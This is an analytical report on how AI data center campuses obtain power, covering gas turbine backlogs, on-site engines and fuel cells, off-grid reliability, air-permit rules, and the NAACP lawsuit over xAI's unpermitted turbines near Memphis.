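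Some manufacturers have shorter queues than others. In mid-2026 Siemens Energy still had slots for 2029 and 2030, though Hang said they were filling very quickly. A company that got a 2029 slot could have a simple-cycle plant running in 2030, somewhat sooner than Holbrook and colleagues suggest for new orders.

Data centers hold only part of this queue, accounting for about 20% of the capacity GE Vernova has under contract. At Siemens Energy, American data center operators placed around 60% of the 14 GW of turbine orders in the first nine months of fiscal 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy’s gas turbine boom brives highest-ever order backlog of €136bn*. Both figures probably understate the industry's role, because utilities also order turbines to serve data centers, as Entergy is doing for Meta's Hyperion campus. Many of the other buyers are in the Middle East. Saudi Arabia,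 which is replacing oil-fired plants with gas, orders more turbines than any country except the United States, according to Cavada.

Turbine makers' prices have risen less than the shortage might suggest. GE Vernova's new contracts cost 10 to 20% more than at the end of 2025. Mitsubishi's prices rose by about 20% in a year, according to a Nikkei Asia interview cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026). But the resold slot that Holbrook and colleagues found cost 46% more than a factory order. The makers evidently charge less than some buyers would pay, which gives people without a project a reason to reserve turbines and resell their places in the queue.

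### How much of the queue one campus needs

We can use GE Vernova's production plans to check how far ahead it has sold. The 2027 and 2029 figures below are interpolations between the company's targets.

| Period | Planned output | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2026 | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 2027 | 20–22 GW | 30–32 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 54–56 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 81–83 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 111–113 GW |

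The company can thus deliver roughly 112 GW by the end of 2030, but it already had 116 GW under contract in mid-2026. That is consistent with its decision to start taking reservations for 2031 that summer. By the end of September it had 122 GW under contract, enough to keep its factories busy until about the middle of 2031.

Firm orders alone fill much less of that time. They made up 47% of the total in September 2025 and should make up about 60% at the end of 2027. If the share in September 2026 was between those figures, GE Vernova had 57 to 73 GW of firm orders, enough to fill its factories until sometime in 2029. If firm orders are mostly for the earlier dates, much of the production for 2030 is reserved by customers who can still drop out.

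A campus the size of Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.26 GW of IT power, would need 2.9 GW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.3. If it generated all its own electricity and kept about 20% extra capacity for breakdowns and servicing, it would need 3.5 GW of generators. That is under a fifth of what GE Vernova now makes in a year, 12% of what it plans to make in 2030, and about 3% of the 112 GW. The owner could get all of these generators if customers holding a few percent of the places in GE Vernova's queue agreed to sell them.

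They would want a high price, but the owner could afford it. A 46% premium on the whole plant would add about $5.2 billion, which is less than three months' revenue even at $10 billion a year per gigawatt.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, has a contract with GE Vernova for just under 8 GW of turbines at a single site in Ohio, MarketBeat reports. This is more than twice what the campus in the example would need, and about 16% of GE Vernova's total planned output for 2028 and 2029. SoftBank has paid more than half of the contract's value but still has to wait, because Strazik doesn't expect shipments to increase much until 2028 and 2029, and the turbines then need installing. He said the project was moving forward but declined to discuss SoftBank's finances.

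Turbine supply limits the industry as a whole much more tightly than it limits one site. Tom's Hardware puts the world's manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year, against more than 100 GW of orders. Siemens Energy estimates that demand would be 70 to 80 GW a year even without data centers, so on these figures the factories couldn't supply all their other customers even if AI campuses bought nothing. Until the factories expand, most turbines that go to AI campuses will be ones that a utility or another country would otherwise have received. The backlog is good evidence that companies can't build dozens of gigawatt campuses on new gas turbines before 2030, but much weaker evidence about how large a single campus can be.

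### How buyers get turbines sooner

In late September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. OnePWR Solutions, a Texas power supplier, had ordered them from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed more money to complete the purchase. Anthropic took over the orders without buying OnePWR. The price includes engineering and construction and works out at $2,000 per kilowatt. That is the top of the range that Pandey and colleagues gave for piston engines in 2025, so Anthropic seems to have paid little extra for orders placed two years earlier. The generators may be engines, since Caterpillar makes both engines and turbines. With the same margin for cooling and spares as above, they could support about 1.1 GW of IT power.

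In July 2026 SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI's Colossus campuses, acquired APR Energy and its fleet of trailer-mounted gas and diesel generators, which can produce more than 1 GW. The generators are already built, and trucks can move them to whichever campus needs them first.

Developers can also use smaller turbines. Crusoe bought 29 of GE Vernova's 34 MW aeroderivative turbines for the Abilene campus, a total of 986 MW. SpaceXAI has installed eight converted jet engines of up to 50 MW each in Mississippi. Retired jet engines are attractive because their blades already exist, but they need more maintenance, have fewer years left, and are not all suited to continuous use.

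The Anthropic, SpaceX and Crusoe purchases come to about 3.7 GW, slightly more than the 2.26 GW campus would need, and all three became public within about three months. But each company bought between 1 and 1.7 GW, and nobody has yet assembled enough second-hand or reassigned equipment for a campus above 2 GW. An owner who did would have to run a mixture of machines, as Meta does in Ohio.

These purchases mostly move equipment from one user to another, but SpaceX's plan to make its own turbine blades and vanes could add to the supply. Elon Musk has named such parts as a major constraint on deliveries, and SpaceX knows how to work with metal at extreme temperatures from making rocket engines. It would still have to match foundries with decades of experience, and a blade that fails can wreck the turbine. If the plan works, SpaceX could keep its existing turbines running more easily and might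 persuade a manufacturer to finish new ones sooner.

### Whether the queue will last

The order books may overstate demand. Developers who don't have land, a customer or finance can still reserve turbines, and some hope to resell their delivery slots. OnePWR's difficulties show that even a customer with an order may be unable to pay for it. If many reservations lapsed, slots before 2030 would become available and the premium on resold ones would fall. That would help smaller companies most, since the richest can already pay the premium. But Siemens Energy's experience suggests that most customers are serious. It aims to turn reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average, and its backlog of firm orders keeps growing.

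Turbine makers have good reasons to expand cautiously. For most of the past decade, their main problem was too much capacity (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). Siemens Energy wrote down the value of its aeroderivative turbine business and reversed part of that loss only in 2026. The makers are now raising output in fairly cheap ways. GE Vernova is adding machines to its existing factories, and Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity for large turbines for a little over ¥100 billion (about $635 million), less than a fifth of what Anthropic's generators cost. GE Vernova could go further, as Strazik said he was not capping output at 30 GW, but factory equipment takes time to install and another six to 12 months to reach full production. A decision in 2028 to expand would therefore do little for campuses that need power by 2030.

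The prospect of AI regulation makes it riskier for turbine makers to expand. Siemens Energy's shares fell in the autumn of 2026 partly because investors feared stricter AI rules in the United States, according to cash.ch's *Hoher Strombedarf*. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, replied that data centers were only part of the company's business. A cap on the size of AI campuses would be one such rule, and turbine makers that expect a cap may add less capacity.

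High demand is also attracting other suppliers. Ansaldo Energia, an Italian maker, has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). This gives buyers another supplier to order from, though Ansaldo needs the same kinds of blades as other makers. Established makers of smaller turbines are already busy. Kawasaki's chairman says its orders for small and medium turbines stretch about five years ahead.

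In *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*, Penrod (2026) reports that Mitsubishi Heavy's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, doubts that campuses will keep buying their own plants, because he expects the cost of running off-grid to drive them back to utilities. Ito also says the effect on his company would be "limited" if some of the expected demand never came. Mitsubishi sells turbines to utilities too, so it has little to lose from such a shift. The shift might make less difference to a large campus than it seems, because a utility that agrees to supply another 3 GW usually needs new power plants, and if they burn gas, it has to order the turbines from the same makers.

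## Running a campus on its own generators

A company that can't get large gas turbines in time can combine smaller machines into a plant of the same size. A year ago, 12 manufacturers had off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts each, and Holbrook and colleagues now count 22. The smaller machines arrive sooner, but an owner who runs a campus on them alone has to keep the supply steady, which the grid normally does.

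### What companies buy instead of large turbines

Companies mostly choose among four kinds of machine. Pandey and colleagues collected most of the figures below for turbines, engines and fuel cells in late 2025. The last column covers nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

| Machine | Unit size | Time needed | Efficiency | Cost per kW | NOx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
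| Jet-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months for delivery, 2–4 weeks to install | 35–40% | $1,700–2,000 | Low with a catalyst, but rises below half load |
| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | 15–24 months for delivery, up to 10 months to install the larger models | 40–45% | $1,700–2,000 | Low with a catalyst |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | A few weeks to install | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 | Very low |
| Gas boiler with steam turbine | 50–300 MW | At least 24 months in all | About 35% | About $2,000 | Low with a catalyst |

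Turbine prices have probably risen since then. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) cites an EPRI manager who found that a kilowatt of turbine capacity, which cost about $2,000 on average, cost about $3,000 half a year later. Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines* gives $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt for new turbines and $1,500 to $1,700 for well-kept used ones. Small used machines can be much cheaper. Two 14.5 MW turbines recently sold for $12.5 million, about a third of the price of new ones, which would have taken five years to arrive.

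Jet-derived turbines are the closest substitute for large gas turbines. They reach full output in five to ten minutes, so they can serve as backup once the grid connection arrives. But they need the same scarce blades as other gas turbines, which limits how fast makers can expand production. ProEnergy, an American firm, avoids this limit partly by building 50 MW generators around engines from old Boeing 747s and 767s. According to Reuters, Crusoe ordered 13 of them in April 2026, totalling 650 MW.

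Piston engines work like truck engines on a larger scale. They run at 600 to 700°C, far cooler than a gas turbine, so makers can use cast iron, steel and aluminum for most parts. Utilities also buy fewer of them than turbines, which leaves more for AI campuses. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. Wärtsilä, a Finnish maker of ship engines, chose to wait and see in 2025 but has since booked about 3 GW of orders from American data centers.

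Engines also use less fuel than simple-cycle turbines, especially at part load. The gas contract for the Nexus Hubbard campus provides 150 million cubic feet a day for about 750 MW of engines. That is roughly 8.6 million BTU per megawatt-hour, or 40% efficiency. Makers quote closer to 45%, partly because they leave out the heat that escapes as water vapor.

A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without burning it, so it emits carbon dioxide but very little NOx. The fuel cells planned for Project Jupiter would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year from 2.45 GW. The Texas environmental regulator, TCEQ, lists 570 tons a year in its summary of VoltaGrid's plan for a plant with Jenbacher engines and catalysts, which would be roughly 2.4 GW judging by its carbon dioxide emissions. Bloom Energy has nearly all the fuel cell orders and said it could make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, so Project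 Jupiter alone would take more than a year of its output. Bloom's stacks, the parts that make the electricity, last only five or six years. The largest fuel cell plants running in late 2025 produced just tens of megawatts.

Developers are reconsidering an old technology, boilers with steam turbines. Steam is much cooler than the gas in a gas turbine, so the blades don't need single-crystal alloys. Babcock & Wilcox, an American boiler maker, is building four 300 MW units for Applied Digital's AI campuses for $2.4 billion, or $2,000 per kilowatt. It has ordered another 1 GW of steam turbines from Siemens Energy for its next project, with delivery in 12 to 15 months, according to BIC Magazine (2026). Siemens Energy quotes three years or more for gas turbines.

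In its brochure *FastPower℠ for Data Centers & Industrial Applications*, Babcock & Wilcox advertises a plant in as little as 24 months. The Applied Digital project will take longer. It got its full go-ahead in March 2026 and is due to deliver 1 GW by the end of 2028 (Pattanaik, 2026). Of the four options, boilers burn the most gas and emit the most carbon dioxide, but in the earlier fuel example they would cost only about $44 million a year more to run than simple-cycle turbines.

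### Shackelford's spare engines

OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County will be the largest test of piston engines so far. Vantage Data Centers is developing the campus, and VoltaGrid, a company that sells power from its own generators, is building the plant. The plant will have a capacity of at least 2,125 MW, and the campus's IT equipment will need 1,400 MW. At Epoch AI's assumed peak PUE of 1.4, cooling and electrical losses raise the campus's demand to 1,400 × 1.4 = 1,960 MW. That leaves at least 165 MW, or 38 engines, to cover breakdowns and servicing.

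The margin depends heavily on the PUE and on how many engines VoltaGrid installs. Pandey and colleagues put the plant's capacity at 2.3 GW. In November 2026 Texas issued a permit for up to 620 engines and 2.582 GW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Cleanview is a research firm that tracks these projects through permits, equipment deals and satellite images. The table gives the spare capacity in each case and its size relative to the load.

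| Generating fleet | PUE 1.3 (load 1,820 MW) | PUE 1.4 (load 1,960 MW) | PUE 1.5 (load 2,100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 engines, 2,125 MW | 305 MW (17%) | 165 MW (8%) | 25 MW (1%) |
| Planned plant, 2,300 MW | 480 MW (26%) | 340 MW (17%) | 200 MW (10%) |
| Full permit, 2,582 MW | 762 MW (42%) | 622 MW (32%) | 482 MW (23%) |

An 8% margin of spare capacity gives more protection when the power comes from many small engines than from a few large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each engine is out of service 5% of the time and that failures are independent. On average, 25 of the 500 engines would be out, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about five engines. The margin covers up to 38 engines being out, and more than that would be out only about 0.5% of the time. A campus that always ran at full load would therefore be short of power for about 44 hours a year.

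Abilene's jet-derived turbines are eight times as large as Shackelford's engines, so Abilene needs a bigger margin of spare capacity for the same reliability. To supply Abilene's peak load of 1,200 MW entirely from 34 MW turbines, Crusoe would need 36 running and about six spares. The third row below uses the earlier example of a campus with five 400 MW turbines.

| Plant | Load | Generators | Margin above load | Time short of power |
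|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford, 500 engines | 1,960 MW | 500 × 4.25 MW | 8% | About 0.5% |
| Abilene, if it were off-grid | 1,200 MW | 42 × 34 MW | 19% | About 0.5% |
| Campus with large turbines | 1,300 MW | 5 × 400 MW | 54% | About 2.3% |

A company that can't get large turbines therefore needs less spare capacity to run off-grid. But the calculation leaves out failures that affect many machines at once, such as a loss of gas pressure or a fault in the control system, and spare engines don't help with those.

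Small machines also need a lot of maintenance. Pandey and colleagues calculate that 500 engines, each due for a minor service every 2,000 running hours, would need more than 2,000 services a year, or about 40 a week. Plants with even smaller engines need many more of them. Oil & Gas Watch's *West Texas ranch could host over 3,400 gas-fired engines for power project* (2026) describes a planned 1,543 MW plant with 3,428 engines.

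It isn't clear whether the Shackelford campus has started operating. In September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues expected it to start very soon. In November Cleanview described construction as well underway but didn't report any engines running. Until that month VoltaGrid had a permit for only 210 engines, totaling 709 MW. With no spares and a PUE of 1.4, those could supply about 500 MW of IT power, so if the campus started before then, they could have powered at most about a third of it.

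### Abilene's turbines and its abandoned expansion

The 29 turbines that Crusoe bought for Abilene can produce up to 986 MW, about 200 MW less than the campus needs at its peak. In late 2025 the site's gas plant had only ten turbines, five from GE Vernova and five from Caterpillar's Solar brand. Their combined capacity was 360 MW, less than a third of the peak load. Abilene can manage with this because it also draws on the grid, and because training runs can tolerate some interruptions. Large clusters of chips fail often, so their operators already save progress regularly.

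Abilene is also some evidence that power limits the size of a site. In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus from 1.2 GW toward 2 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) describes failed financing talks and a winter outage that disrupted liquid cooling in several buildings. It also cites a report in The Information that power for the expansion was about a year away, by which time Nvidia would have a better chip. OpenAI chose to put the capacity at other sites. A power delay may have kept one campus smaller without reducing OpenAI's total computing capacity.

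### Keeping an off-grid supply steady

Training makes power demand swing unusually sharply. Tens of thousands of chips work in step on the same calculation, drawing full power while multiplying numbers but much less while exchanging results or saving progress. Meta reported that the power use of a cluster with 24,000 chips and 30 MW of IT power could change by tens of megawatts almost instantly (quoted in Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025, *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*). To steady the demand, engineers added a software setting that gives idle chips meaningless work. At a gigawatt campus, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

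Generators can't adjust as fast as training loads, which swing within fractions of a second. Fossil-fuel generators typically change their output by 5 to 50 MW a minute. Gas engines can be much quicker, and POWER Magazine (2026) describes a Caterpillar model that goes from zero to full load in about seven seconds.

Inertia covers the gap. When demand jumps, the spinning parts of every generator on the network give up some of their energy and slow down slightly, which lowers the frequency of the current below its normal 60 cycles a second (60 Hz in the United States). The initial rate of the fall is:

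Fall in frequency per second = 60 Hz × power shortfall ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity)

Here H is the number of seconds for which the spinning parts could supply the generators' full output from their stored energy. Suppose H is three seconds and a paused training run resumes, adding 200 MW of demand. The frequency would start falling by 1 Hz a second on an off-grid campus with 2,000 MW of generators, but by only 0.03 Hz a second on a grid with 60,000 MW running. Without correction, it would reach 59.4 Hz in 0.6 seconds on the campus and in 18 seconds on the grid. Texas's grid can stay below that level for only nine minutes before protective breakers trip.

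An off-grid plant must also supply its own fault current, the surge that trips a circuit breaker during a short circuit. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current into a fault, but batteries and fuel cells are limited by their electronics to about 1.2 to 2 times. A breaker set to trip at three times the normal current would work on a plant with engines but might never trip on one with only fuel cells.

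Turbines also pollute more at low load. Their burners keep pollution down by mixing the fuel with plenty of air, but this works only above about half of full output, or 35% with upgrades. Below that, the controls switch to a richer flame and emissions jump. On the campus with five 400 MW turbines sharing a load of 1,300 MW, each turbine runs at 65%. If a pause in training halves the load, they drop to about 33%, below even the upgraded limit. The operator could shut two down, but restarting them takes far longer than the chips need to resume work.

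Holbrook and colleagues report that demand at Colossus 1 swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings can twist a turbine's shaft back and forth at its natural frequency and shorten its life. In response, xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries, which absorb power when demand drops and release it when demand rises. Their capacity is at least seven times the swings, which also leaves room for backup power.

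Other companies use different devices for the same purpose:

- Flywheels store energy in a heavy spinning wheel and can supply or absorb power for 5 to 30 seconds.
- Synchronous condensers are spinning machines, much like generators without an engine. They add a little inertia and plenty of fault current. VoltaGrid combines them with its engines.
- Supercapacitors release their charge almost instantly, and Bloom uses them with its fuel cells.

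The cost of batteries is unlikely to stop a rich company. An executive at Liberty Energy, a power supplier, said in July 2026 that its data center clients install half as much battery power as gas power on average. At 2024 prices from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 1 GW of two-hour batteries would cost $380 to $800 million, which is small compared with the cost of the campus. Scale is a bigger worry for fuel cells. At Bloom's usual ratio, Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, but the largest precedent Holbrook and colleagues know of is 58 MW.

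### From orders to running plants

The companies have ordered far more on-site power than they have running. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI campuses, but expect only about 3 GW of American IT power to run on it by the end of 2026. Comparing the two figures requires converting IT power to generator capacity. At Shackelford's ratio of 1.5 MW of engines per megawatt of computing, 3 GW of IT power needs about 4.5 GW of generators, or 6% of the orders.

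Cleanview's independent counts are consistent with this. In June 2026, *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* found four operating sites with a combined 2 GW, including 1.5 GW at xAI's two sites. By October, operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*. If these figures are for generator capacity, the almost 4 GW operating in October would support about 2.6 GW of IT power, close to what Holbrook and colleagues expect by the end of the year.

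Counts of proposals are much higher but less informative. In August 2026, Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks power plants, counted 189 GW of American gas plants in development for data centers, nearly double the figure at the end of 2025. Piston engines made up 45 GW of that, more than triple their total six months earlier. The group's project manager said in Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (2026) that it was "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals had a real chance. BloombergNEF counts 181 GW worldwide, but EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* notes that this isn't a forecast of construction.

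Even a permit doesn't mean that anyone will build the plant. In November, Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* counted 24 GW of on-site gas plants with permits in Texas, but only about 3 GW was operating or under construction. Fermi's campus, still without a tenant, had shown no noticeable construction for months when Cleanview checked satellite images in June.

Only a small share of the generators on order are running, but this is still weak evidence that most orders will fail, because many are recent. Companies ordered about 20 GW of the 75 GW in the second quarter of 2026 alone. With delivery times of 15 to 24 months, those engines would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site power to at least double each year for several years. If it doubled every year from 3 GW of IT power at the end of 2026, it would reach 48 GW at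 the end of 2030. That would take about 72 GW of generators, close to the 75 GW already ordered.

The first real test will come in 2027, when Cleanview estimates that another 10 GW could open if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule. Some surely won't, but the success of the few largest campuses matters most for a facility cap, and they are more likely than most projects to have a tenant and funding. Amazon, for example, has begun clearing land for a campus in Texas with a planned 7.5 GW gas plant, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026).

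A shortage of workers could delay even well-funded projects. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that data center construction will be short 288,000 workers in 2027. Piston engines require electricians, who are also needed to build the campus itself. Boilers require boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200 of them. Fuel cells require neither boilermakers nor specialized pipe welders, which is one reason to pay more for them. Higher wages can draw workers from other projects, but training new ones takes years. Transformers and switchgear may also arrive late, because the power plant and the data center need much of the same equipment.

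The evidence on reliability is thin. Holbrook and colleagues report that people in the industry talk more and more about reliability problems, but don't name the sites. In Virginia, Vantage has run a data center on eight small gas turbines since September 2025 because the utility couldn't connect it for years. Crusoe and Redwood Materials reported 99.2% availability over seven months at a small data center in Nevada that runs on solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. The American grid averages 99.93%. Both sites are far smaller than Shackelford. Shackelford's engines will be under the most strain in summer, when cooling takes the most power.

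## Air permits and gas supply: xAI near Memphis and Project Jupiter in New Mexico

A company that has generators still needs air permits and gas to run them, and money speeds these up less than it speeds up getting equipment. The outcomes so far have differed at two campuses of more than a gigawatt each. xAI, now SpaceXAI, ran dozens of turbines near Memphis without air permits while it waited for permanent ones. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, Oracle has put up buildings for OpenAI, but they have no power, and the state hasn't decided whether to permit the plant that would supply it.

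### How an air permit works

Under the federal Clean Air Act, states issue most air permits, using rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. The rules for a new power plant depend on its potential to emit, which is the pollution it would release if every unit ran at full output all year. The owner can lower this figure only by accepting an enforceable limit, such as a cap on output or running hours.

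Suppose a 250 MW gas plant emits 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilowatt-hour. Its potential to emit is:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 million g a year

That is 219 metric tons, or 241 US tons, the unit used in American permits. The plant is just under the threshold for the strictest federal rules, which apply to a new "major" source with the potential to emit at least 250 US tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. Another 10 MW would put it over that threshold.

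The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against xAI, sets out what the owner of a major source must do. Before building, the owner must get a permit and show by computer modeling that the plant won't push local pollution above federal limits. The plant must use the best available control technology, which means cutting emissions as far as regulators consider achievable after weighing the cost. The public must have a chance to comment, and regulators have up to a year to decide once the application is complete. A plant below the major-source threshold usually needs only a simpler state permit.

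For some kinds of industrial plant, including large power plants that burn fossil fuel to make steam, the threshold is 100 tons a year instead of 250. The lower threshold therefore applies to boilers with steam turbines and most combined-cycle plants, but not to engines or simple-cycle turbines. A developer who adds steam equipment to save fuel may then need a permit that is harder to get. Any plant that could emit 100 tons a year also needs a federal operating permit, but this rarely delays an opening because the owner can usually apply after the plant starts.

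The rules are stricter where the air already fails federal standards. In areas with too much smog, the threshold for NOx is at most 100 tons a year and falls to 10 tons in the worst places. A plant above the threshold must match the lowest emission rate any similar plant has achieved, almost regardless of cost. Its owner must also buy offsets, which are cuts in pollution by other sources nearby. A rich company can afford expensive offsets, but only if another polluter has cuts to sell.

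The table shows how large a plant could be before its NOx emissions reached each threshold. It scales emission estimates for three real projects in proportion to plant size.

| Equipment | NOx per kWh | Size at 100 tons a year | Size at 250 tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's trailer-mounted turbines in Southaven | 0.36 g | 29 MW | 73 MW |
| The 250 MW plant in the example | 0.10 g | 104 MW | 259 MW |
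| VoltaGrid's engines with catalysts | 0.025 g | 420 MW | 1,050 MW |
| Project Jupiter's fuel cells | 0.0016 g | 6,600 MW | 16,600 MW |

With clean enough machines, a company could thus power a gigawatt campus and stay below the major-source threshold for NOx, though it would also have to stay below the thresholds for carbon monoxide and every other regulated pollutant. Under a 2014 Supreme Court decision, carbon dioxide alone can't make a plant a major source, so a plant that emits millions of tons of it can still count as minor.

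Splitting one plant between two permit applications doesn't necessarily help the applicant, because regulators add the emissions together if the two halves are on adjoining land, belong to the same industry and have the same owner or operator. The same test could help define a single site under a facility cap.

Vehicles and portable machines fall under separate rules and don't need these permits. A portable engine normally keeps that status if it stays in one place for less than a year. Some local regulators applied the exemption to turbines on trailers, but EPA rejected that reading in a January 2026 rule on turbines. According to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, the agency confirmed that large gas turbines need construction and air permits. As the NAACP notes, EPA's older emission standard for turbines also treats a turbine as stationary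 if it doesn't propel itself while working, even when it sits on a vehicle "for portability".

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI opened Colossus 1 in June 2024 and ran it on as many as 35 turbines without permits, according to SELC's *xAI built an illegal power plant to power its data center* (2026). SELC is the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP together with Earthjustice. It had hired a firm to fly over the site and count the machines.

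Local officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days, and xAI said the turbines complied with all applicable laws. SELC replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had already passed. NewsOne's *NAACP Says It Will Sue Elon Musk's AI Company* reports both positions from a 2025 Associated Press article, published while the county was still considering xAI's application to keep 15 of the turbines. xAI also promised equipment to reduce the turbines' emissions and cited its local spending, including $35 million for a substation and $80 million for a water recycling plant.

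The dispute never reached a court. After the NAACP gave notice that it would sue, xAI removed the turbines it had not applied to keep, and the county granted a permit for the other 15. In December 2025 the county's Air Pollution Control Board upheld that permit, though its members were skeptical about the turbines, as The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI’s air emissions permit valid* (2025) reports. By then xAI had already received power for about a year without a permit.

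### Across the state line to Southaven

Colossus 2 is in Memphis too, but xAI put the gas plant for it about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) therefore regulates the plant, rather than the county that handled Colossus 1. In July 2025 MDEQ wrote that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. They could run for up to 12 months without a permit.

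xAI installed at least 27 turbines between August 1 and December 18, 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, according to the NAACP's allegations as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The NAACP estimates that they could emit more than 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the federal line.

The permit for permanent turbines took only 53 days to go from draft to approval. MDEQ published the draft on January 16, 2026, and held a public hearing on February 17, where more than 200 residents came to object, according to a protest letter from the NAACP (2026). On March 10, the state's permit board approved 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW. An xAI representative told the board that approval would "unlock the power needed for the next era of AI innovation" and promised jobs and economic growth, the Mississippi Free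 Press reported.

The permitted plant should be much cleaner for its size. xAI's application puts its potential emissions at just over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants and more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The 27 trailer-mounted turbines have about 40% of the permitted plant's capacity, but their NOx emissions alone could exceed its total for harmful air pollutants. Much of the harm that the missing permits cause to people living nearby comes from this difference.

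The NAACP and other groups appealed against the permit because it required no emissions offsets. EPA lists DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, as meeting federal air standards, so the stricter rules for areas that fail them don't apply automatically. But Mississippi's own plan requires offsets wherever measured pollution exceeds the standards, regardless of EPA's listing, and the groups say smog in the Memphis area exceeds them. The permit board held a hearing on November 9 and 10 and upheld the permit, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

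Meanwhile xAI kept adding temporary turbines. Emails from regulators showed 59 without permits in July, about twice as many as the company had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). By the end of that month there were 69. If the newer ones were the same average size as the first 27, the whole temporary fleet could generate almost 1.3 GW, slightly more than the permanent plant that is supposed to replace it.

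xAI then agreed with MDEQ to remove all 69 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said this would take a year, as Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, reported. In the autumn MDEQ let some of them run for five months beyond the 12-month limit because the permanent turbines were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The turbine shortage thus became a reason to keep the unpermitted machines running longer.

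xAI has started installing its permanent plant in Mississippi. The eight converted jet engines there do have state permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. Together they can supply at most 400 MW, a third of the capacity that the board approved in March. SELC is challenging these engines too, arguing that xAI undercounted their emissions and hasn't shown that they meet the limits for pollutants such as formaldehyde.

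### The lawsuit over the temporary turbines

The NAACP sued xAI on April 14, 2026, under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups sue polluters. It wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, order xAI to fit the best available controls, and impose a penalty for each day of violation. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction to shut the turbines down while the case continued, arguing that xAI had kept adding turbines instead of dealing with the violations (Lotshaw, 2026, *NAACP Urges Miss. Judge To Turn Off XAI Gas Turbines*).

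xAI asked Judge Debra Brown to dismiss the case on three grounds. It argued that the turbines were mobile and so exempt, that the plaintiffs couldn't show the personal harm they need in order to sue, and that private suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional because enforcing federal law is the government's job.

The Justice Department joined the case in June to have it dismissed, and EPA's administrator backed the motion in July (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). In January, however, EPA had said that such turbines need permits. The government claimed that only it could decide whether to enforce the law. It also said that the turbines mattered for national security because the Pentagon uses a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, for intelligence and targeting. It added that Mississippi was responsible for permits and had decided that xAI didn't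 need one.

Judge Brown rejected the government's motion on October 19. She found that no plausible reading of the Clean Air Act would let the government end a private suit on its own, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. She also held that the national security concerns were irrelevant to the case (Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). On October 30 she rejected all three of xAI's arguments. She reasoned that the turbines can't be mobile sources because they are large and don't propel themselves while working.

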